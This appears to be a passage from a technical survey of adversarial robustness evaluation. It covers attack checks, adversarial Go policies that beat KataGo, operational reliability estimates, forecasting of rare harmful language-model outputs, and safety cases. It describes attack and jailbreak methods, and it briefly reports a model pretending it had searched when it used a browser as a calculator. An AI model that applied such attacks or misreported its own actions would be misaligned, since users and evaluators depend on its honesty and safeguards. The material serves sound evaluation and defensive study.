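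Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that involve no randomness. It found a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one model, and for 13 of them the difference was more than 10 percentage points. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the designers had used a search with 180 restarts, which took much more computation. A well-known adversarially trained network dropped only from 47.0% to 44.0%, so AutoAttack also helped to show which defences had some real effect.

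AutoAttack can miss errors. It left a k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.5% accuracy, while the adaptive attack by Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16%. The two teams may have tested separately trained networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is very large. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, lists the best known accuracy for each model next to the AutoAttack result, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

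A certificate can prove a limit on how much further a stronger attack could lower the measured accuracy, which an attack alone can't do. For one MNIST network with an L∞ limit of 0.3, AutoAttack left 93.96% accuracy, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. No future attack within that L∞ limit can therefore lower the figure on that test set by more than 0.64 percentage points. Most of the other networks have no such proof.

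### Five checks on a failed search

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists checks that would have exposed mistakes in earlier tests. Five of the checks compare the results of searches whose relative strength is already known.

1. **With an unlimited perturbation, the attack must succeed on every image.** An L∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that limit. If an attack still fails with unlimited changes, someone has applied it wrongly or the gradients are misleading it. One of the 13 defences showed this sign: the designers' attacks failed on some MNIST digits even at 0.5. Raising the limit should never lower the success rate either.

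2. **More steps must not reduce success.** If they do, the steps are probably too large or the program is not keeping the best result so far. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether success increases. If it does, the search stopped too soon and the reported robustness is too high. Attacks with full access to a CIFAR-10 or ImageNet model usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps, but one defence required a million.

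3. **An iterative attack must beat a one-step attack.** Many small steps should achieve at least as much as one large step. If the single step does better, the iterative search is probably stuck at a point where the loss is higher than at its neighbours, and the large step has jumped past it.

4. **An attack that uses gradients must beat one that doesn't.** Gradients are extra information, so if they don't help, the model is probably masking them. On the adversarially trained network mentioned above, the better of AutoAttack's two PGD versions left 44.3% accuracy and Square Attack left 53.1%, which is the expected order. On the k-Winners-Take-All network, they left 32.3% and 20.4%. Testers should also compare image by image, because an average can hide images on which only the search without gradients succeeds.

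5. **Random sampling must not find errors that optimisation misses.** If it does, the optimisation needs improving. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images.

A failed check shows a problem with the search, but the model may still be robust. The MNIST network with the proof fails the fourth check because Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 93.97%, while the better PGD version lowered it only to 94.88%. The gradient attack was weaker than it should have been, but a better one could have lowered accuracy only a little more.

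Random changes may also beat PGD for an unexpected reason. On another of the 13 defences, Tramèr and colleagues found that PGD did badly, but trying a few thousand random changes per image brought accuracy on MNIST below 50%. The defence makes random choices while classifying and misclassified even unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same image repeatedly. At a 5% chance per attempt, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed 92% of the time.

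Running the same attack on the model without its defence is another useful test. If the attack fails there too, it is probably broken.

Passing every check does not prove that a defence is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass them all. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the published tests of the noise-based detector, yet their adaptive attack completely defeated the detector.

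### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The same problem arises in the board game Go, where computers have played better than any human for years. The inputs are board positions, and there is no ε. Researchers train a second program to steer the game towards positions that the first program handles badly.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It looks ahead before each move, and the number of positions it examines, called visits, determines how well it plays. At 64 visits it is superhuman. They trained an opponent on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters.

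Wang and colleagues' first opponent won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead, by tricking it into passing too early. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. They then added a rule to stop KataGo from passing early and trained a new opponent, which lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger. The new opponent won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

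The opponent loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by reaching positions that hardly ever occur in KataGo's games against itself, so the weakness did not show up in KataGo's excellent average results.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added hand-written positions with rings of stones to its training.
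- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent and the opponent then learned to beat the new KataGo.
- They trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design.

They then trained new opponents against each defended program:

| Defended program | Opponent | Program's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
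|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | new type, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | retrained, ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | from the last round, ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | trained separately, ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | trained separately, ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | retrained, ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Tests against the old opponents would have made both programs look much more robust. The program trained with added positions never lost to the original ring-capturing opponent, and the program from the nine rounds of training lost only a few per cent of games to the opponents it had trained against. To a person, the new ring attacks look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against.

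The 4% win rate in the fifth row reflects the limits of the search for attacks. The separately trained opponent stopped improving and won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, but the opponent from the last round beat the same program in 42% of games at 16 times as many visits. Similarly, three intermediate versions of the program seemed unusually hard to beat during the nine rounds, but the final opponent later beat them all. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier opponents had got stuck during training.

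The defences increased the computation needed for attacks, especially when the program looked far ahead. Even so, the opponent in the first row needed only 6% of the computation that went into the program it attacked, the one from the last round 26%, and the separately trained one less than 5%. These shares are low partly because the program's total seems to include the computation used to teach it Go in the first place. Within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a Go program might become robust if it could train against a large enough variety of attacks, which would require a way of producing them with less computation.

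Expert searches against language models in 2025 and 2026, such as the UK AI Security Institute's, likewise kept succeeding.

### Reporting a failed search

Besides the budget and the access to the model, a report on a failed search should state whether anyone adapted the attack to the defence and whether the results passed the checks. With invented figures, a good report could read:

"AutoAttack and an attack designed for this defence (1,000 steps, ten random starts per image) had full access to the model. For 620 of 1,000 test images, neither attack found an error within an L∞ distance of 8/255. Doubling the steps found no more errors, and all five checks passed. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 62%, and a better search could lower that limit."

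## Turning robustness figures into a reliability estimate

A system's failure rate in use depends on its robustness and on which inputs it receives and how often, so a robust accuracy of 62% does not mean that it will fail on 38% of its inputs. The usual measure of that rate for a classifier is the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi), where the operational profile determines how likely each input is.

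### Why average robustness is not a failure rate

Test sets rarely contain each kind of input in the same proportion as it occurs in use. CIFAR-10 contains as many frogs as trucks, but a camera beside a motorway records almost no frogs, so an unweighted average of the test results would give frogs far too much weight in a reliability estimate for that camera.

Robust accuracy also doesn't weight the changes to each input by how often they occur in use. A model can also be stable at an input because it predicts the same wrong label throughout the ball around it.

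Suppose a camera system misclassifies 1 in 10,000 inputs in clear weather and 1 in 10 in fog. Its pmi is the average of these error proportions, weighted by how common each condition is:

| Share of fog | Contribution of clear weather | Contribution of fog | pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0001 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 10% | 0.90 × 0.0001 = 0.0001 | 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.010 |

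Moving the system to a foggier place makes it fail nine times as often, but every certificate, radius and robust accuracy figure stays the same because the model hasn't changed.

### Adding up small cells

Dong and colleagues estimate the pmi by applying this weighted sum to thousands of small regions, which they call cells. Their main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, a railway technology company. Its data are points in a square, in two classes that could represent red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps:

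1. Divide the input space into cells so small that each should have only one correct label. The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues use squares with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell. They use kernel density estimation, which places a bell-shaped curve over every recorded input and averages the curves. The height of the result at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, is the cell's probability.
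3. Estimate the proportion of each cell that the model gets wrong, by running it on random inputs from the cell. Recorded data in the cell supply the correct label. If there are none, the model's own most common answer in the cell serves as the label. If the recorded data have conflicting labels, the whole cell counts as wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's probability by its error proportion and add the results.

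If w_i is the probability of cell i in use and e_i is its error proportion, then

pmi = Σ w_i e_i.

Both numbers are estimates, so each has a variance. If the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

Σ [e_i² Var(w_i) + w_i² Var(e_i) + Var(w_i) Var(e_i)].

The pmi estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance is an approximate upper bound with 97.5% confidence.

Suppose the weather example has two large cells, clear weather and fog, and 10 of 1,000 recorded inputs came from fog. The tester runs the model on 10,000 inputs from each condition and finds 1 error in clear weather and 1,000 in fog. The pmi estimate is 0.0011, with a standard error of 0.00033 and an upper bound of about 0.0017. The variance formula attributes about 90% of the variance to uncertainty about how common fog is. Better weather records would therefore improve the estimate a lot, while running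 the model on more foggy images would barely help.

### What the method produced

The table gives the results for the Siemens data and two other artificial sets of points. The image results come from the first version of the method, in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*.

| Data | Error on the test set | Average error proportion, all cells weighted equally | Estimated pmi |
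|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the Siemens data, weighting by use raises the figure from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the inputs cluster near the decision boundary, where most errors occur.

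The published upper bound for the Siemens data is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. This seems to be a mistake. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives about 0.88%, but the published figure matches adding 1.96 times the variance. The bounds for the other two sets of points show the same pattern, and they are about 1.6% and 0.8% when recalculated.

Even the corrected Siemens bound is only half the error on the test set. This discrepancy is serious because, if the test inputs are a random sample from the operational profile, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the pmi, with no need for cells. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the robustness of models trained on such simple data. A small test set could explain part of the gap, and so could two features of the method.

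Labelling empty cells can lower the estimate. If the model misclassifies every input in an empty cell, its own vote supplies the wrong label and the measured error proportion is zero. Smoothing the operational profile also lowers the estimate. The bell curves have a width of 0.2, 50 times the width of a cell, so they move probability away from the crowded area around the boundary and into places where the model rarely errs.

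### The difficulty with images

A photograph has far too many numbers for a complete set of cells. Cutting the range of each number in a CIFAR-10 image in half would produce 2^3072 cells, a 925-digit number.

Both versions of the method therefore use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compresses an image to a few numbers (8 for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) and reconstructs an approximate image from them. The probability estimates use these numbers, while the robustness tests use balls of pixel changes around full-sized images.

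The first version divides the compressed space into cells and tests only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported speeds, this took about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10. It gives no confidence bound for either dataset. The paper suggests testing until the cells cover, say, 99% of use, and counting the rest as entirely wrong to be safe. But at 99% coverage, the untested cells add one percentage point to the pmi, so the method could not support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000.

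For CIFAR-10, the estimated pmi is nearly three times the test-set error. The method assumes that all pixel changes within a ball are equally likely, so it measures errors on images with added noise. If the camera in use produces cleaner images, the estimate is too high.

The 2022 version tests a random sample of k balls around images from the data set and averages their error proportions, weighting each ball by its estimated probability. This seems to count the operational profile twice. If the data set represents use, common inputs already appear more often in the sample, and the weights then increase their influence again. Suppose fog makes up 10% of use and 10 of 100 sampled images show it. A plain average of the error proportions gives the correct pmi of 0.010. If each clear image has a weight of 0.9 and each foggy one 0.1, fog's share of the total weight falls to 1.2% and the estimate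 falls to 0.0013.

Dong and colleagues are open about most of the method's assumptions:

| Assumption | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The recorded data represent use | Developers usually collect training data in balanced proportions, and future use may be unknown |
| All inputs within a cell are equally likely | Real variation, for example in lighting, may follow another distribution |
| In every cell, the model does better than random guessing | It may do much worse in some regions |
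| The estimates for different cells are independent | Dong and colleagues call this "hard to justify in practice" |
| For images, most uncertainty comes from testing only a sample of balls | The bound ignores errors in the estimated profile and error proportions |

The independence assumption makes the bound too low for the Siemens data. Neighbouring cells get their probabilities from the same wide curves, so if one cell's probability is too low, its neighbours' are probably too low as well. The variance formula treats these errors as unrelated, so they cancel out.

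The method can still show a possible loss of reliability that a robustness score would not. Dong and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to recognize five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its average precision, a standard score for object detection, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. Their pmi estimates suggested that such a large drop could make the robot less reliable overall, even though adversarial training had improved reliability in their other experiments.

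### Testing without a single failure

A more direct way to estimate the pmi is to draw inputs at random from the operational profile, label them and count the model's errors. If there are none, the test still gives an upper bound on the pmi.

If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent draws without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

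(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n draws can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. For 1,000 draws, that bound is about 0.3%. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 draws without a failure. If one draw fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 draws to show the same thing.

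A system that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate slightly below 1 in 10,000, has about a 5% chance of getting through the test's 30,000 draws without a failure. Even a system with a tenth of that failure rate has only a 74% chance.

The draws also have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 30,000 frames in 17 minutes, but they all come from the same road in the same weather, so they might count as only a few draws. Retraining the model generally means starting the count again, because the new model may fail on inputs that the old one got right.

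### One failure in a billion hours

The most critical functions of an airliner commonly have a target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the rule of three applies to hours as well as draws, so supporting this target with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or 342 years for a thousand systems running at once.

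Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded in 1993 that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults, and found that these still need too much testing. Running several separately written programs together does not solve the problem either, because the calculation depends on the assumption that they fail independently. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours could in principle have a very low joint failure rate, but not if the same difficult input makes both fail.

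*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 work on the same limit. It also reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify is "relatively modest".

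These arguments concern conventional software but apply at least as strongly to machine-learned models. The rule of three uses only test outcomes, so the system's inner workings don't matter. A person must also know the right answer for every input, which can be expensive for photographs and is even harder when a language model gives long answers.

### Why a failed attack is not failure-free testing

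Suppose an attack takes 1,000 steps on each of 30 images and finds no errors. Although it has run the model on 30,000 inputs, the rule of three does not give an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the error rate, because the inputs are not independent draws from the operational profile. Each step depends on the previous one, and all the inputs stay close to the 30 original images. If none of those images shows fog, the attack provides no information about how the model handles fog.

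A successful attack doesn't give a failure rate either, because a model can have a very low pmi and still be easy to attack.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such searches predict failures in use poorly. The OpenAI study covered three successive updates of the GPT-5 language model and nine kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment. One set of forecasts came from a uniform sample of real conversations, and the other came from "challenging prompts", which were real requests that had made earlier models misbehave.

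In 13 cases, the true rate of forbidden content in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The sample of ordinary conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about what chance would give. For example, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but neither model produced any in response to the challenging prompts.

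The levels also differ greatly. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in response to 21% of the challenging prompts in that category and in 0.063% of its responses in actual use, so the first rate is more than 300 times the second. Both figures are useful, but only the second estimates how often users will see such content.

When attackers are among the users, nobody can fix the operational profile in advance. The probability that a user enters a jailbreak nobody knows about is practically zero, but once someone publishes it, thousands of people may use it on the same day.

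### When conditions change

Every pmi estimate assumes that future inputs will resemble the recorded ones. If some conditions become more common but the error proportion within each condition stays the same, the pmi rises by at most a factor of c, where c is the largest factor by which any condition's frequency increases. In the weather example, fog becomes ten times as common and the pmi rises by a factor of 9.2. This limit can't be used when a condition never occurred in the records, such as snow for a system tested only in summer.

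A model that is robust to small changes still needs testing under new conditions. Scher and Trügler cite earlier research finding that image networks robust to adversarial examples are not necessarily robust to naturally occurring perturbations. Dong and colleagues recommend continuing to estimate the operational profile while the system is in use, and using a method to detect sudden changes.

Williams and colleagues tested how well records of past use predict a new model's failures after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. Another language model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of responses showing each kind as the forecast and compared it with the actual rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts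 before looking at the actual rates, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release.

Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

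To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in conversations from its own period of use. Comparing these results with the forecasts isolates the effect of changes in what users ask, which was at most a factor of about 2.5. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved.

Still, the forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most clearly where the rate had changed substantially. Someone deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know about those changes, so the method is more useful than its average accuracy suggests.

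Forecasts based on older conversations were less accurate but still somewhat useful. When Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. They warn that none of these results shows how accurate forecasts would be if a new model had an entirely new ability, because people would then start using it in new ways.

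Use of a model also changes between releases. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this variation may reflect updates to the model's instructions. A single pmi figure for the whole period would have hidden the weekly changes and the differences between models.

The sample size limits what such a test can find. Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. If a single appearance were enough for them to notice a behaviour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.0004% on the rate of each kind. They assumed more cautiously that their automated search would reliably detect only behaviours that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten different kinds, which raises the bound to about 0.003%,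 or 1 in 35,000. A behaviour that rare could still occur many times a day in a popular chatbot.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such failures from a much smaller sample.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually pass a single test even though it carries a risk. Measuring this probability for every query therefore gives much more information than counting failures.

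The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries increases:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the sample.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each one to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, to forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

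The straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that, in a sample of 1,000, 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million and 0.1% have one of at least 1 in 1,000. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 3, and the forecast keeps halving it:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p | Forecast highest elicitation probability |
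|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0.75 | 18% |

No query in the sample had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will cause one about 1 time in 6. This forecast is sensitive to the fitted line. If each step multiplied −log₁₀ p by 0.6 instead of 0.5, the last forecast would be 8%.

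Many small risks can also add up, even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests, and in most experiments the behaviour being forecast was producing one specific sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. In 34% of cases the forecast was too low, which is more dangerous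 than being too high.

A smaller experiment, closer to real use, sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term from the instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method assumes that the sample and future queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't account for users who change their approach after a refusal. It also depends on the shape of the extreme tail, which Jones and colleagues estimate from only ten queries. Their longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to the billions that popular models receive each day would cover more than six. They expect the method to extend to that scale, but they couldn't check this because generating and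 testing billions of queries would have cost too much.

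## Using robustness figures in a safety argument

A robustness figure describes only the model, which is one part of the deployed system that a safety claim covers. Engineers usually defend such a claim with a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. To use a robustness figure in that argument, engineers have to work out which of the model's errors are hazardous, whether those errors persist over successive inputs, which of them other safeguards catch, and who chooses the inputs.

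### From a missed frame to a missed braking

Suppose a car has a camera that takes ten frames per second and a classifier that labels each frame "pedestrian" or "clear". A pedestrian steps into the road, and for one second, or ten frames, braking can still prevent a collision. To avoid braking for one or two false detections, the system brakes only after the classifier has labelled three of these frames "pedestrian". It therefore fails to brake in time if the classifier misses the pedestrian in at least eight of the ten frames.

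Only one kind of error causes this failure. Labelling an empty road "pedestrian" can cause needless braking, which is a different hazard and needs its own figure.

If the classifier misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the probability of at least eight misses in ten is

45 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9 + 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 1 in 2.7 million encounters.

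The misses are not independent, because frames a tenth of a second apart show the same person in the same coat and the same light. Suppose one pedestrian in ten wears dark clothes at night, and the classifier misses 91% of the frames that show such a person but only 1% of the others. The overall miss rate is still 10%. But the system has a 95% chance of failing to brake for someone in dark clothes, so it fails in about 9.5% of all encounters, which is about 250,000 times the rate from the first calculation.

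When the camera misses a pedestrian, a collision follows only if the other safeguards fail too. Suppose a radar misses 10% of pedestrians and the driver fails to react in time to 20%. Multiplying these two rates by the camera's miss rate gives a collision in 0.19% of encounters. This again assumes that the failures are independent, but a driver is also likely to overlook a dark coat at night. If the driver fails to react in time to 80% of the pedestrians that the camera misses, the figure rises to 0.76%. With one such encounter per 10,000 hours of driving, that is about 8 collisions per 10 million hours. Assuming independence throughout would have given less than one per trillion hours.

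A certificate for a single frame adds little to this calculation. It might cover changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel, but the car moves 1.4 metres before the next frame, which changes many pixels by far more. Testers learn more by replaying whole recorded approaches and counting how many produce three detections in time. Each approach counts as one trial, however many frames it contains.

The calculation also holds only if nobody is trying to fool the camera. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists physical attacks that have worked, including T-shirts that defeat face recognition and patches that make a vehicle read a stop sign as a speed limit. If someone wears a pattern that hides them from the classifier, the pattern is in all ten frames, and the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians no longer applies.

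### Evidence from a taxiing aircraft and two simulated systems

Mangal and colleagues argue that certified robustness in ℓp norms, such as L2 and L∞, is still worth pursuing. They concede that whether a robust model makes the surrounding system safe is a "relatively unexplored question", but cite two studies as evidence that it can.

One of them, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), examines an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. The team ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and, for each true position and heading, counted how often it gave each possible estimate. They put these frequencies into a simple model of the controller and the aircraft, then used a program to calculate the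 probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

TaxiNet classified the heading correctly for 70% of the images. Its most dangerous mistake in this model is to classify an aircraft heading right as heading left, because the controller may then steer it further to the right. It did this for 10.7% of the images in which the aircraft was heading right. Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a check that rejects an image and takes a new one if TaxiNet's internal values match a pattern typical of errors. The check accepted 82% of the images, and TaxiNet made the dangerous mistake on 4.8% of the accepted images in which the aircraft was heading right. The calculated probability of a system failure also fell.

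This shows that more accurate perception can make a system safer, but it doesn't test robustness. The check was not a robustness certificate, partly because the available certification tools did not suit TaxiNet's design.

The calculation also treats successive images as independent. In the published code, the system gives up after ten rejected images in a row. If each rejection is independent, the probability of this is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this low probability as a sign that the fail-safe works well. But images taken moments apart from the same spot will tend to pass or fail together. A follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), partly addresses this by estimating separate error rates for bright and dark conditions and analysing 20 steps in each.

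The other study, *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), did use certificates. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues designed controllers for a robot that must avoid collisions and for a system that alerts inattentive drivers. A controller could act differently depending on whether the network's latest prediction had passed a confidence threshold, a local robustness check, both or neither. The table shows how far the best controllers fell short of those possible with perfect perception. Smaller values are better, and the two columns have different scales.

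| Checks available to the controller | Robot | Driver alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 300 |
| Confidence threshold | 0.14 | 48 |
| Local robustness | 0.13 | 78 |
| Both | 0.11 | 41 |

Predictions that passed the robustness check were more often correct, so the controller could act on them and be more careful with the rest. This is good evidence for using certificates as a filter while a system runs. However, a confidence threshold was nearly as good for the robot and better for the driver alerts. Both tests were simulations without an attacker, and an attacker can often make a model give wrong answers with high confidence. A certificate is more useful against an attacker. If it holds at the input the system receives, no change within ε can have altered the prediction, although the prediction may have been wrong from the start.

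Mangal and colleagues go further and suggest that making the network itself more robust can directly improve the system's safety. Neither study tested this. Robust training may not improve safety when it reduces accuracy, as it did for Dong and colleagues' wheeled robot.

The danger of an error also depends on where the system is at the time. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compares a simulated vision-guided taxiing aircraft with one that has perfect perception, and finds that vision errors cause extra safety violations mainly near the edges of the runway. Designers can also leave the network unchanged and build a controller that tolerates its errors. Sun, Musavi and colleagues did this for lane keeping in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022), and *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception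 Models and Control* (2019) did it for lane keeping and automatic braking, all in simulation.

### Whether small perturbations are the right threat

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They see no clear security reason to treat errors close to correctly classified inputs differently from other errors. For example, someone trying to get a malicious file past a filter doesn't need the file to resemble a particular harmless one.

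Mangal and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection. A small-norm limit understates what attackers can do, because they can make larger changes, but also overstates it, because few can control every pixel. They defend the limit as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses. A model that fails under changes nobody can see must be relying on the wrong features. A program can check a distance, but nobody can write a general definition of "looks the same" that it could check. The methods also work for some other changes, such as rotations, by limiting the angle instead of the pixels.

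Certificates are also valued because new attacks cannot overturn them. They prove that if a model is correct and certified on 60% of inputs, no attack that changes each input by at most ε can push its accuracy below 60%. The proof assumes that the true label never changes within that distance, and it does not cover larger changes.

The evidence on real attackers mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Jailbreaks for language models can be long new texts, and the programs that beat KataGo at Go steered it into unusual positions. Neither attack involves a small change to a particular input. Small-norm limits do fit some applications quite well. Mangal and colleagues mention web content altered so that an ad blocker fails to recognize it as advertising. The advertiser controls every pixel and wants the advertisement to look the same to readers.

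Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, questions whether a model needs adversarial robustness if no attacker can reach it. His argument uses "safety" in a philosophical sense, in which a belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong. Suppose a model diagnoses Covid correctly but mistakes SARS for Covid. Its Covid diagnoses can be safe in a hospital with almost no SARS patients, but where there are many, even a correct diagnosis is unsafe because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Safety in this sense depends on the conditions in which the model is used.

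Vandenburgh applies the same reasoning to attacks. People are not adversarially robust either, since a good enough liar can fool anyone, but we can still learn from what others tell us when liars are rare. Whether we can rely on a model likewise depends on how likely an attack is where it operates, so keeping attackers away from the inputs can substitute for making the model robust. He makes an exception for places where nobody can secure the inputs and attackers are likely to be sophisticated, such as social media.

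This approach is reasonable for a hospital scanner, where the evidence would be about who can alter the images. It doesn't work for a braking system, because nobody can control what pedestrians wear. Vandenburgh's condition also isn't enough for a safety case, because it depends on how easily an error could occur but not on how much harm it would do. An attack with a probability of one in a million may be too remote to undermine knowledge but still far too likely to accept if it could kill hundreds of people.

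Mangal and colleagues therefore disagree most with Vandenburgh about systems that attackers can't easily reach. Records of attempted and successful intrusions would help resolve that disagreement, but a better robustness score would not settle it.

### How search effort enters a misuse safety case

Anyone can type into a public chatbot, so a safety case that covers deliberate misuse has to consider how much effort an attacker needs and how many attackers will make that effort. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out such a case for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They consider novices who have less than $30,000 and spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

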